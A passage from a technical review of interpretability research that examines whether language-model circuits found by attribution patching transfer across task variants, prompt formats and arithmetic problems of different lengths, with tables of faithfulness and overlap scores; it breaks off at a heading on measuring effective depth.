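Each task's circuit fails on the other task, but the mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit. A researcher who saw only the last row could easily conclude that a single mechanism handles both tasks.

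The mixed circuit is mostly a combination of the other two. Of its connections, 28% belong to both dedicated circuits, 15% only to the addition circuit, 55% only to the entity-binding circuit, and 2% to neither. All three circuits are the same size, so the mixed one contains only 43% of the addition circuit, yet it scores just as well on addition. The other 57% of the addition circuit must have been unnecessary or replaceable. This is less surprising given that each circuit has about 50,000 connections, 5% of Llama's roughly one million.

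With this method, Rai and colleagues found the same pattern in all ten combinations of task pair and model they tested, and every mixed circuit scored at least 0.46 on both of its tasks. With plain attribution patching, the pattern appeared in seven of nine combinations. In one of the two exceptions, addition with entity binding on Llama, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding. Circuit discovery can therefore merge two mechanisms without any sign in the faithfulness score, but it doesn't always.

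### The test on 136 pairs of variants

A model might also use different mechanisms for different prompts within a single task. To test this, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks: 7 of the indirect-object task, 17 of entity binding, 5 of addition and 3 of a task in which the model continues a repeated list of names. The variants differed in complexity (three people instead of two), syntax (a passive sentence) or domain (letters instead of names). For each variant, they used 600 prompts to find a circuit and 200 others to test it.

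They compared two variants only if these differed in one respect, and only on models that could do the task reasonably well. The models were GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which gave 136 usable pairs. For each pair they calculated

shortfall from i to j = f(C_j, D_j) − f(C_i, D_j)

where f is faithfulness, C_i and C_j are the two circuits, and D_j is the set of test prompts for variant j. The formula compares a circuit from elsewhere with one found for that variant, on the same prompts.

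A small shortfall could be due to chance, so they set a noise threshold for each variant:

1. Draw 200 prompts at random from the variant's test set, allowing repeats, and measure the faithfulness of its own circuit on them.
2. Do the same with a second draw and record the difference between the two scores.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times and take the value that 95% of the differences stay below.

A transfer fails if the shortfall is larger than both variants' thresholds. The median threshold was 0.056, and the highest was 0.219.

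Rai and colleagues report the outcomes by task. For the indirect-object task, combining their scores and totals also gives the outcomes by type of change.

| Task and change | Transfers both ways | One way | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, more people or an added sentence | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Indirect object, word order or passive voice | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| Indirect object, letters instead of names | 0 | 0 | 3 |
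| Entity binding, all changes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition, all changes | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated lists, harder patterns | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transfer both ways. If each direction counts separately, 172 of 272 transfers (63%) succeed. Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mainly reflect that task.

The noise threshold accounts only for variation due to the choice of test prompts. It was calculated with the circuit held fixed, but a different set of 600 prompts would have produced a somewhat different circuit with a different score. Failures by a small margin are therefore doubtful. In three of the seven pairs that fail in both directions, the smaller shortfall exceeds the threshold by 0.02 or less.

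The test is also lenient in that it counts only shortfalls as failures. On Qwen, the circuit for lists of eight items scores 1.98 on lists of two items, while the two-item circuit scores 1.11. This counts as a successful transfer even though the eight-item circuit greatly exaggerates the model's behaviour. In the indirect-object circuit, a score far above 1 was the sign of S2 hacking. A test based on distance from 1 would probably find fewer pairs that transfer both ways.

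### From the first item to the eighth

The clearest failure is in entity binding with eight items, where only the position of the item the prompt asks about changes. One prompt lists a fan in box E, a computer in box H and six more items, then asks about box E. Another asks about the last box. The table compares the faithfulness of Qwen's first-item circuit at each position with that of the circuit found for that position.

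| Position of the item | First-item circuit | Circuit for that position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 7 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 0.27 | 0.93 |

The eighth-item circuit scores 0.93 on its own questions, so the first-item circuit falls short by 0.66 on them. (The main text gives 0.93 as the first-item circuit's score on its own questions, but the full results give 0.80.) The eighth-item circuit scores 1.22 on first-item questions, so the transfer works in only one direction.

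The circuits for neighbouring positions have a Jaccard overlap of 0.60 to 0.76, and the overlap falls steadily with distance to 0.41 for the first and eighth positions. Faithfulness declines only a little up to the seventh position and then drops sharply. Overlap in connections therefore roughly predicts whether a circuit will still work.

Differences in difficulty can't easily explain the drop, because the prompts are equally long and Qwen answered at least 96% of questions correctly at the first, fourth and seventh positions, the only ones for which the paper gives its accuracy. The model may be able to find the last item by recency, since it comes directly before the question, but the experiment doesn't test this. Rai and colleagues also cite a study that found three interacting mechanisms for entity binding where earlier circuit research had described one.

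### Harder prompts and reworded prompts

Circuits tend to transfer from more complex variants of a task to simpler ones. In all three models, the indirect-object circuit for sentences with three people also works on sentences with two, but the two-person circuit fails on sentences with three. Entity binding shows a similar asymmetry. On Qwen, circuits from shorter lists fell short by at least 0.1 on longer lists in 15 of 21 cases, while circuits from longer lists fell short by that much on shorter lists in only 2 of 21. On Llama, the figures were 8 and 3.

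One would expect this from recruitment. But one-way transfer can also occur because one of the two circuits is poor. Qwen's circuit for three-item lists scores only 0.41 on its own prompts, while the circuits for the other six lengths score between 0.82 and 1.55 on those prompts. All six therefore transfer to three-item lists, whatever mechanism the model uses.

Qwen answered 68% of questions correctly when the list had two items and 98% when it had five, so the lists the researchers defined as more complex were generally easier for this model.

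The repeated lists are a better test of difficulty. In the harder versions, two similar lists alternate, and the model has to look further back to tell which one it is continuing. GPT-2 Small's accuracy fell from 100% on the easiest version to 65% on the hardest. The circuit from the easiest version still scored 0.89 on the hardest, compared with 0.82 for the hardest version's own circuit. Circuits transferred both ways in all nine pairs, which is fairly good evidence of reuse.

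Rewording a task also often leads to one-way transfer. Seven of nine pairs that differ in word order or voice transfer only one way, as many as for pairs that differ in complexity. On Llama, the circuit for sentences that name the giver first scores 1.01 on sentences with the opposite order, while the circuit for that order scores 0.85. The circuit for the opposite order fails on giver-first sentences. Neither order seems to need an extra step, and Llama answers both perfectly, so one-way transfer alone is weak evidence that the model uses new parts for a harder prompt. But Llama's circuits for three ways of asking for a sum in words were almost interchangeable.

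Replacing names with letters reduced transfer the most. The model had to complete "When Person X and Person Y went to the store, Person X gave a drink to Person", and neither the circuit for names nor the circuit for letters transferred to the other version in any of the three models. These two circuits also had the lowest overlap of any variants of this task, at 0.30 to 0.39. They may differ because "Person" comes before every letter, so heads that continue repeated text can help to predict the answer. Replacing names with letters changed the circuit more than adding a third person did, even though a reader would see the same task with different labels.

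### Sorting prompts before looking for circuits

Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts before finding a circuit for each group. They start with each prompt's attribution scores for all connections, keep the strongest connections that together account for 99% of the total, and compress the scores to 20 numbers per prompt. A standard clustering algorithm then groups prompts with similar patterns. The algorithm receives no task or variant labels.

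On all three models, every cluster contained prompts from only one task. The clusters also largely separated the two variants in the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, with 87% to 100% of prompts falling into clusters dominated by one variant, compared with an expected 50% for random groups.

Within a task, however, the researchers had to tell the method how many variants there were. When the method chose the number of groups itself, it typically split two or three variants into about ten groups. Four of the seven pairs produced circuits that each explained a different variant, but random groups also produced some separation of this kind in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping.

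Similar attribution patterns are also not the same as a shared mechanism. On Llama, sums in digits and sums in words fell into entirely separate clusters, although each format's circuit, when tested on the other format, scored within 0.03 of the circuit dedicated to that format. In that case, the clusters may reflect the form of the prompt. The method seems useful for suggesting where a dataset might contain several mechanisms, but researchers still have to test the circuits to confirm this.

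### Whether a task has a complete circuit

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found a separate circuit for each prompt instead of averaging over prompts. They tested GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M on identifying indirect objects, choosing a year later than a given one, and making a verb agree with its subject. In each task, the models tended to use different circuits for prompts from different templates.

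In GPT-2 Small, the templates for verb agreement formed two groups, with substantial circuit overlap within each group and almost none between them. The position of the noun that determines the verb may explain this split. In some templates that noun is the last word, while in others, such as "The author from the villages", the model has to carry information about it past another noun. If this is the reason, the templates differ in what the model has to do as well as in wording.

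Since people can express a task in countless ways, Wu and colleagues doubt that researchers can find a complete circuit for it or reliably predict how editing a circuit will affect an unfamiliar template. In one example, they patched a circuit from one prompt to encourage a plural verb on another prompt, but the model became more likely to use a singular verb.

Their warning about editing is well supported, but the argument against complete circuits is weaker. An unlimited number of templates doesn't imply an unlimited number of circuits, and the agreement templates formed only two main groups. A modest number of circuits might cover most ordinary wordings. It would then be hard to know which circuit a new prompt uses, and Wu and colleagues say there is no principled way to tell yet.

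They also tested whether sparse models, whose weights are mostly zero, use one circuit for all templates, since earlier work had found smaller circuits in such models. As the models became sparser, overlap between templates increased, but so did overlap between different tasks. The increase may therefore mean only that the models have fewer components to use, so each one is used for more templates and tasks.

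### How much of the disagreement is noise

Two circuits can differ even when the model does exactly the same thing, because researchers estimate both from a limited number of prompts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) calculated the exact effect of patching each connection in GPT-2 Small and found that the effect's standard deviation across prompts was typically about half its mean. Attribution patching, which approximates these effects, increased the standard deviation, often to more than the mean.

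Averaging removes much of this variation. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the average over 600 prompts has a standard error of about 4% of the mean (1/√600 of it). The strongest connections should therefore keep their places in the ranking. But a circuit includes only the connections above a cut-off, and many weaker connections may have averages within a few per cent of it. Small errors then determine which of these enter the circuit.

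Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new datasets by resampling their prompts and found a circuit for each. The average overlap between these circuits was 0.56, compared with 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts instead. On average, then, paraphrasing changed circuits less than resampling did, although Wu and colleagues cite this work as evidence that paraphrasing can change circuits dramatically. The two averages are not fully comparable, because the prompts for verb agreement were not paraphrased. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum overlap of 0.8 under resampling for calling a circuit stable.

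Some of the circuits in this study were too small or too inaccurate to be of much use in understanding the model. For indirect objects in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the circuits found under different settings had 3 to 12 connections and disagreed with the full model's answer on at least 69% of prompts. Low overlap between circuits that don't explain the behaviour is weak evidence that the mechanism itself is unstable.

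Rai and colleagues provide a more useful comparison for their variants, an overlap of 0.58 between circuits found from two separate halves of one variant's prompts. The table shows this overlap and the median overlaps between variants as the share of each circuit that also appears in the other.

| Circuits compared | Jaccard overlap | Share of each circuit in common |
|---|---|---|
| Two halves of the same variant | 0.58 | 73% |
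| Variants that transfer both ways | 0.54 | 70% |
| Variants that transfer one way | 0.55 | 71% |
| Variants that transfer neither way | 0.45 | 62% |

For most pairs, changing the variant reduces overlap only slightly more than changing the sample does. Noise could therefore account for most of the structural difference between typical variants. The comparison probably overstates the noise somewhat, because half a dataset gives less precise scores than a whole one. It is also of little use for explaining failures of faithfulness, which would require knowing how much the two half-sample circuits differ in their scores on the same test prompts.

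Better estimates can remove some of the noise. Integrated gradients multiply the total change in an activation by the average gradient along the way. Wu and colleagues instead use conductance, which multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in activation during that step, then adds up the results. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 0.9 in the first of two steps and to 1 in the second, and the gradient is 1 in the first step and 0.1 in the second. The output then changes by 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91, which is also the conductance. Integrated gradients give 1 × 0.55 = 0.55. Circuits found from different samples of 1,000 prompts overlapped at least as much with conductance as with integrated gradients, and often more.

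Another source of instability in faithfulness scores is that the formula divides by how strongly the full model distinguishes the clean prompt from the corrupted one. If that difference is 0.01 and the circuit produces 0.21, the score is 21, although the absolute gap is only 0.20. Wu and colleagues found that the most extreme scores on single prompts usually arise this way. Because of the same problem, Rai and colleagues had to exclude one pair of variants on Qwen, where the noise threshold was about 1.2.

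### Why the same heads can belong to different circuits

These results seem to conflict with those of Nainani and colleagues, who found that GPT-2 Small reused every head of the indirect-object circuit when "Mary" appeared twice. In the newer study, Rai and colleagues tested the same model on an almost identical variant, which added the sentence "Mary was talking on the phone". Nainani and colleagues report a 92% overlap in connections with the original circuit, but Rai and colleagues found overlaps between 0.52 and 0.57 among the original, three-person and added-sentence circuits.

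Part of the difference comes from whether overlap is measured in heads or in connections. A head stays in a circuit as long as one of its connections does, so two circuits can contain the same heads but link them differently. In large circuits, overlap in heads may not mean much. GPT-2 Small has about 32,000 connections, so a circuit made of the top 5% has about 1,600. That is an average of 20 connection ends for each head or layer of neurons, so most heads would probably appear in any circuit of that size.

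The two studies also define connections differently. Nainani and colleagues counted a connection between two components at the second "Mary" separately from a connection between the same two at "John", and every connection they added joined components that were already connected at another position. Rai and colleagues combined all positions in the sentence, so those additions would not have changed their circuits. This difference alone should have made the overlap Rai and colleagues found higher than the one Nainani and colleagues found.

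Rai and colleagues more likely found lower overlap because of circuit size and the way they searched. The original circuit has 110 connections, which researchers selected by patching and interpreting heads, and Nainani and colleagues built on it when they searched for new circuits. Rai and colleagues ranked every connection afresh for each variant and kept about 1,600, including many weak ones near the cut-off. Their two circuits could share the same strong core even though the weaker connections around it changed.

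The baseline matters too. Nainani and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit with average values, which removed the signal that "Mary" had appeared twice and caused S2 hacking. Rai and colleagues used values from a corrupted prompt in which a new name replaced the second "John" but "Mary" still appeared twice, so the signal remained. This may be why the original circuit greatly outperformed the model in the first study but had a faithfulness score of only 0.61 in the second, although the two studies also calculate faithfulness differently.

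Changing the baseline need not replace any of a circuit's connections, even when the overlap looks low. On the task about years, Méloux and colleagues found 16 connections in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with a corrupted prompt as the baseline and 28 with average values. The overlap was 0.571, or 16/28, so the larger circuit must contain all of the smaller one.

Rai and colleagues also repeated some of their tests on GPT-2 Small by patching each connection directly instead of estimating its effect with attribution patching. With this method, the circuits for the original sentences and for those with the extra "Mary" transferred in both directions. The original circuit scored 0.95 on the new sentences, compared with 0.92 for the dedicated circuit, and both circuits scored 0.94 on the original sentences. This agrees much better with the earlier finding of reuse. The circuits for names and letters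 still failed to transfer in either direction, scoring 0.62 and 0.65 compared with 0.90 and 0.94 for the dedicated circuits, so errors in attribution patching can't explain that failure.

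## Arithmetic in digits, in words and at greater length

Arithmetic lets researchers change a task in small steps. They can write the same sum in words, use longer numbers or include a third number, and still know the right answer. They also have a fairly detailed account of how language models add, so they can predict what should happen to a circuit when the sum changes.

### Rules of thumb

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) traced how four models complete arithmetic prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama-3-8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last token. MLP neurons in the second half of the model then raise the logit of the answer.

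Each of these neurons responds to a simple property of the problem, rather than carrying out the column subtraction that children learn. One neuron in layer 24 is active on subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and it makes numbers in that range more likely. This neuron alone can't distinguish 158 from the rest of the range, but other neurons favour other sets of numbers. Suppose a second neuron favours numbers ending in 8 and a third favours results from 130 to 160. If each of the three adds 1 to the logits of its numbers, 158 is the only number that gains 3.

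Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics. They matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operator to at least one such rule. When they set all the neurons for one rule to zero, accuracy on sums that fit the rule fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%, and fell less on other sums. Accuracy on the sums that fit the rule didn't fall further partly because each sum fits several rules.

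If this account is right, different problems should use different neurons even when they are equally hard. For example, 226 − 68 and 940 − 15 both start with an even number, but their results are far apart, so they share only some rules. The "subtraction neurons" found by averaging over many problems would then be a pool, with each problem using only part of it. The pool also differs between operators, and about 45% of the important neurons for each operator were unique to it. Problems with larger numbers should also involve some new neurons, whether or not the model does anything extra to handle the difficulty.

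In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits of the answer. In one example, they ran a model on 347 + 231, which is 578, but gave the units neurons the activations they had on 261 + 512, which is 773. The model answered 573. In Llama-3-8B, swapping one group's activations changed the answer as intended on 51% of additions for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds.

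The two accounts are partly compatible, since a neuron that favours answers ending in 8 implements a rule of thumb and also helps to determine the units digit. But the groups are hardly compact, as together they included about 60% of the MLP neurons in an average layer. The main experiments also used only three-digit numbers without carries, so they don't show whether the model uses more groups for longer numbers.

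### The same sums in four formats

De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) test format most directly, in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*. They gave 2,000 addition and subtraction problems to 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The problems used numbers of two or three digits. Half had two numbers and half had three, and half of all the problems needed a carry. Each problem appeared in digits ("44 + 22 =") and in English, Spanish and Italian words ("forty-four plus twenty-two equals"), preceded by one solved example in the same format.

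Attribution patching needs a second prompt with a different answer, so de Varda and colleagues swapped every plus and minus sign, turning 44 + 22 into 44 − 22. Researchers normally measure how strongly the model prefers the correct answer, 66, over the other prompt's answer, 22. That is a poor measure for a model that usually gets the sum wrong, because it finds the neurons that would have produced the right answer instead of those that produced the model's actual answer.

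They therefore used the model's own answers. If the model says "fifty-six" to the first prompt and "twenty-two" to the second, the preference on any prompt z is

m(z) = log P("fifty-six" given z) − log P("twenty-two" given z)

Write x for the original prompt and x′ for the one with swapped signs. They rescaled the preference to

M(z) = (m(z) − m(x′)) / (m(x) − m(x′))

which is 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the other, so that they could average over problems. With M in place of the usual logit difference, de Varda and colleagues scored every MLP neuron at the last token of the prompt and kept the top 1% for each format.

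Swapping the signs leaves the numbers unchanged, so a neuron that only represents the value of "forty-four" scores zero. Much of the models' difficulty with these formats probably comes from reading number words, and this method would mostly miss the neurons that do that.

| Format | Median accuracy | Jaccard overlap with the digit circuit | Share of each circuit in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | n/a | n/a |
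| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 25% |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 14% |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 13% |

The overlap expected by chance is about 0.005, so even the Italian circuit's neuron overlap with the digit circuit is about 14 times the chance level. In every model, English had the highest overlap and Italian the lowest.

Across the 13 models, overlap also tended to rise with accuracy. The correlation was 0.75 for English, 0.58 for Spanish and 0.47 for Italian, though the Italian correlation was not significant. These correlations do not control for model size, which varied widely. Larger models may be better at number words and also have more overlap for some other reason.

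### When the digit circuit is not engaged

De Varda and colleagues then added up the attribution scores of the neurons in the digit circuit for each individual problem. They call this total the problem's loading. High loading means that the digit neurons account for much of the model's preference for its answer.

Correct answers had higher loading than wrong ones in every combination of model and verbal format with at least 30 correct answers. The correlation between loading and correctness was significant in 12 of 13 models for English, 11 for Spanish and 9 for Italian. The median correlations were 0.38, 0.32 and 0.29, respectively.

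They confirmed this with real activation patching. While a model read the prompt with swapped signs, they gave the digit neurons their values from the original prompt and measured how much of the original preference returned. The model was right more often on problems where more of the preference returned. This correlation was positive in 35 of 38 combinations and much stronger than for random neurons from the same layers.

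Accuracy was close to zero when loading on the digit circuit was low. When loading was high, the model was more likely to be right but still often failed. De Varda and colleagues conclude that one can predict failure more confidently than success, since a model that engages the circuit can still go wrong in other ways.

Some of this asymmetry could arise because the models fail so often. In Italian, always predicting failure would be right 93% of the time for a typical model. If accuracy rises from 2% at low loading to 40% at high loading, the uncertainty about each answer rises from 0.14 to 0.97 bits, because uncertainty is greatest at 50%. If accuracy instead rose from 60% to 98%, success would become easier to predict than failure. Testing for the same asymmetry in a format where models mostly succeed would help separate the two explanations.

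### Compared with probes and output entropy

A circuit measure is useful for prediction only if simpler measures don't predict as well. De Varda and colleagues compared loading with four alternatives on Llama-3.1-8B. Two were probes, simple classifiers trained on 2,000 other digit problems to predict from the model's activations whether its answer would be right. The other two, taken from the model's output, were the average log-probability of its answer and the entropy of its next-token prediction, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens.

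They entered all five measures into one regression and divided the explained variance among them. Loading accounted for 11.0% of the variance in correctness in English, 5.3% in Spanish and 6.0% in Italian. Entropy accounted for 11.9%, 20.4% and 11.1%. Loading remained significant in all three languages and did at least as well as either probe.

Predicting failures in words was a harder test for the probes than predicting failures in digits, because they were trained on digit problems and failures in words may have different causes. A probe trained on a few hundred sums written in English might do better, but someone would have to mark those sums first. Neither loading nor entropy needs marked answers, and entropy is much easier to compute. For an engineer who only wants to know which answers to distrust, entropy seems the better choice, with loading as a possible supplement.

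De Varda and colleagues acknowledge that entropy often does better. They also say they have no theory of why overlap and accuracy correlate, or when the relationship should break down. They measured which neurons the formats share but did not establish what those neurons compute, so they can't distinguish reuse from a change of role.

### Whether a quarter of the neurons is a shared circuit

An overlap of 0.145 is hard to reconcile with the conclusion of *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) that arithmetic is largely form-invariant at the level of neurons. The study tested three Llama-3 models on the same calculations written as symbols, Python code and word problems.

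The measurements differ much less than the conclusions. For each format, Naganna and colleagues kept the top 200 neurons in each of the last 16 layers of Llama-3-8B, or 3,200 in total. They report 784 addition neurons shared by all three formats. If both figures refer to the same selection, the shared neurons are 24.5% of each set. Random selection would give less than one shared neuron on average.

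Two of the formats must share at least as many neurons as all three do, so their Jaccard overlap is at least

784 / (3,200 + 3,200 − 784) = 0.14

This is a minimum, so the overlap between any two formats could be much higher. But the share common to all three formats almost equals the share de Varda and colleagues found for digits and English. One group emphasises the quarter that the formats share, and the other emphasises how much the overlap varies.

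That quarter may matter more than its size suggests. When Naganna and colleagues replaced the activations of all other neurons in the later layers with averages, the model kept nearly all its performance on addition and subtraction. They left the attention heads and the first half of the model untouched, so the test shows only that the shared neurons can finish the calculation once the rest of the model has put the numbers into a usable form.

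The experiments also differ in answer format. In the one by Naganna and colleagues, the answer was always a single token containing a number in digits, whereas in the one by de Varda and colleagues, switching from digits to words also changed the answer from "66" to "sixty-six". Neurons that raise the logits of digit tokens can be common to code and word problems but should be less useful for writing an answer in words. Posing sums in words but asking for answers in digits would separate the effect of reading number words from that of producing them.

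*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) did change both question and answer to English words, but its circuits consist of connections between attention heads and MLP layers. It used sums with three small numbers, such as 2 × 12 + 3, and kept the top 2.5% of connections. The table shows the faithfulness of each format's circuit on sums in words and in digits.

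| Model | Accuracy, digits | Accuracy, words | Digit circuit on words | Word circuit on words | Word circuit on digits | Digit circuit on digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.0% | 85.2% | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.8% | 77.2% | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | 60.0% | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 82.2% | 45.4% | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
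| Gemma-2-2B | 66.6% | 41.2% | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.41 |

In the four larger or more accurate models, the circuit for sums in digits works almost as well on sums in words as the dedicated circuit does, and vice versa. The circuits for differently worded sums that Rai and colleagues compared behave in much the same way. This is good evidence of reuse, although no circuit reproduces much more than 60% of the model's behaviour even on its own format. And in Llama, a circuit for an unrelated task, completing phrases such as "roses, and other", scores 0.31 on sums in words, compared with 0.51 for the dedicated circuit. About three-fifths of the dedicated circuit's score could therefore come from components that any task of this kind would select.

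Studying connections also hides changes among neurons. This study treats each MLP layer as one component, although a layer in a model like Llama contains about 14,000 neurons. Digits and words can use different neurons in layer 20 while the connections into and out of that layer stay the same. The same model can therefore have high transfer between connection circuits and a neuron overlap of 25%. An engineer could probably use the digit circuit to find the right layers for sums in words, but shouldn't assume that a monitor on individual digit neurons would still work.

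A neuron shared across formats may still follow different rules in each. Naganna and colleagues classified the shared neurons separately for symbols, code and word problems. In Llama-3-8B, 54% of the shared neurons for addition and 24% of those for subtraction received exactly the same labels in all three formats. Each neuron can have several labels, so an exact match is a strict test. The average Jaccard overlap of a neuron's labels between any two formats was 0.83 for addition and 0.73 for subtraction, which suggests that most of these neurons keep much of their role.

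### Longer numbers and nested expressions

Changing a problem's format does not change the calculation. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) instead changed the problem's length and structure, and proposed that a model should generalise better across a task if it uses the same circuit throughout.

Sun first divides the task into subtasks, for example by the number of digits in each operand. The circuit for each subtask lists the estimated harm from ablating every connection, so there is no arbitrary cut-off. The similarity of two circuits is Spearman's ρ, the correlation between their rankings of the connections by harm. Suppose the estimated harms for three connections are 5, 2 and 0.1 on short sums and 8, 0.3 and 1 on long ones. The rankings are 1, 2, 3 and 1, 3, 2, so ρ = 0.5.

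Stability is the average ρ over pairs of subtasks, with common subtasks counting for more. If the task can be divided in several ways, Sun uses the division with the lowest average. A model is ε-stable if its stability exceeds ε.

In the main experiment, Gemma-2-2B added two numbers of one to eight digits each, which gives 64 combinations. Sun linked any two whose circuits had a ρ of at least 0.6, and roughly five groups emerged:

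- both numbers had the same length;
- their lengths differed by one digit;
- the first number was longer;
- the second number was longer;
- the second number had a single digit.

At a threshold of 0.4, all 64 combinations formed one group, so the circuits do have something in common at every length.

The order of the numbers affected both the circuit and the accuracy, even though it doesn't change the sum. Gemma-2-2B did better when the longer number came first, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points. Sun infers that the model has not learned that addition is commutative. But Gemma 2 models split numbers into single digits, so the order also changes each digit's position. Some of the difference between circuits may reflect how the model finds the digits rather than how it adds them.

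Sun says stability predicts generalisation, but for addition the evidence is mostly that accuracy drops at the boundaries between groups. Stability does not correlate with accuracy across the 64 combinations. Within two of the groups, a curve based on repeated small errors fitted the accuracies with an R² above 0.99, but it had three adjustable parameters for eight points, and almost any smooth decline would fit well.

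The rankings are also hard to interpret. Gemma-2-2B has about 79,000 connections, and Sun used only the top 200 to draw its circuits. Those 200 make up 0.25% of the ranking, so ρ depends almost entirely on the order of connections that have little effect. Two subtasks could have a low ρ despite sharing all their important connections, or a high ρ despite differing in the most important ones. Comparing the rankings from two samples of sums of the same length would show how much of the difference between subtasks is noise.

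The second experiment used Boolean expressions, which combine "True" and "False" with "not", "and" and "or". Sun tested phi-1.5, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on expressions that varied in length, bracket depth and operators. If "not" is the only operator, brackets never change the answer. The model nevertheless used a significantly different circuit when the expression had brackets, and its accuracy fell by 40%.

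Brackets can matter when an expression also contains "and". "Not False and False" is false, but "not (False and False)" is true. The model again used different circuits with and without brackets, but this time its accuracy hardly changed, so a change of circuit does not always accompany failure. Sun argues that stability is desirable only where the subtasks require the same procedure. This is reasonable, but it means someone has to understand the task before they can tell whether a low stability score is a problem.

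### Separating demand from failure

Models fail more often on harder problems, so a difference between the circuits for easy and hard problems may come more from the failures than from the difficulty itself. For example, a model might use the same neurons whenever it adds correctly and guess with other neurons when it can't. If it got 90% of short sums and 30% of long ones right, the average circuits for short and long sums would differ considerably, even though the mechanism for adding was the same.

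Nikankin and colleagues and Naganna and colleagues dealt with this by finding circuits only from arithmetic problems that the model got right, but this selects for easier problems. Llama-3.2-1B solved 73% of multiplications written in Python but only 21% of those written in symbols. Keeping only correct answers leaves most of the Python problems and probably the easiest fifth of the symbolic ones, so the comparison loses much of the difficulty it might have measured. Brain-imaging researchers have the same problem when they discard slow trials.

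Both groups also examined failures separately. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 correct sums with 50 incorrect ones and found, contrary to their expectation, that the incorrect sums matched more rules of thumb. However, the matching neurons gave the right answer slightly less total support in those sums. This looks more like weaker engagement of the usual neurons than a switch to others, although 100 sums is a small sample.

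Naganna and colleagues studied calculations that a model got right in code or as a word problem but wrong in symbols. They copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one, which corrected more than 97% of failed additions and subtractions. They conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit, not from the use of a different one. But the copied activations came from a run that had already worked out the answer, and these neurons write the answer. The repair therefore shows that the formats share a way of writing the answer. Different heads or earlier layers could still have caused the original failure by giving those neurons the wrong input.

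De Varda and colleagues kept problems the model got wrong, so they needed a measure based on the model's own output. As a check, they drew new samples from 20,000 problems so that Llama-3.1-8B was right on exactly 80% in each format. A digit circuit found from the 1,600 correct problems predicted accuracy in English, Spanish and Italian with correlations of 0.38, 0.30 and 0.38. For a circuit found from the 400 incorrect problems, the correlations were −0.05, 0.11 and 0.10. Successful runs therefore seem to contain the useful circuit, but a circuit found from 400 problems is also noisier than one found from 1,600. Using 400 of each would have been a fairer comparison.

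With accuracy held at 80%, the circuit from any format predicted accuracy in every other format, with correlations from 0.26 to 0.53. This supports a common arithmetic circuit and suggests that digits are special mainly because models succeed with them. But the overlaps of 0.145, 0.078 and 0.069 come from the original samples, in which most verbal answers were wrong. Some of the difference between the digit and Italian circuits may therefore reflect the difference between right and wrong answers.

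Sun included problems whether or not the model solved them. Sun scored each digit of the answer as if the model had got the earlier digits right, so an early mistake did not affect the scores for later digits. Even so, Gemma-2-2B's accuracy falls steeply as the numbers get longer, so its circuits for long sums come from many more failures than its circuits for short ones. The groups of circuits could therefore reflect length or error, and this experiment can't separate the two.

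Kisako and colleagues also kept sums that models got wrong, and their results suggest that a model can fail without much change to the connections in its circuit. Qwen3-1.7B got 82% of sums right in digits and 45% in words, but its digit circuit still scored 0.49 on words, compared with 0.56 for the circuit dedicated to words.

Difficulty could also explain part of the link between loading and correctness. A sum with two short numbers is easier than one with three long numbers in any format. If the digit circuit also has higher loading on easy sums, loading will predict correct answers even if it has no influence on them. The regression by de Varda and colleagues controlled for the model's confidence but not for the number of terms, digits or carries. Their 2,000 problems vary in all three, so they could examine the effect of demand by comparing easy and hard sums that the model answered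 correctly. They could also examine the effect of failure by comparing correct and incorrect answers to equally hard sums.

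## Whether harder problems use more layers

More of the brain's multiple-demand network becomes active as a task gets harder, but a standard transformer runs every layer exactly once for each token, however hard the next token is to predict. Only the importance of each layer can vary. A model might compute an easy answer in the first half of its layers, so that the rest contribute little, but need nearly all of them for a hard answer.

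Effective depth is the number of layers that contribute usefully to an answer. There is good reason to expect it to rise with difficulty, because each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. A calculation whose steps each depend on the previous one therefore takes at least one layer per step, unless the model uses a shortcut or writes down its intermediate results. If effective depth does rise, a function that researchers found in one layer on easy problems may finish several layers later on hard ones.

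### Three ways to measure effective depth

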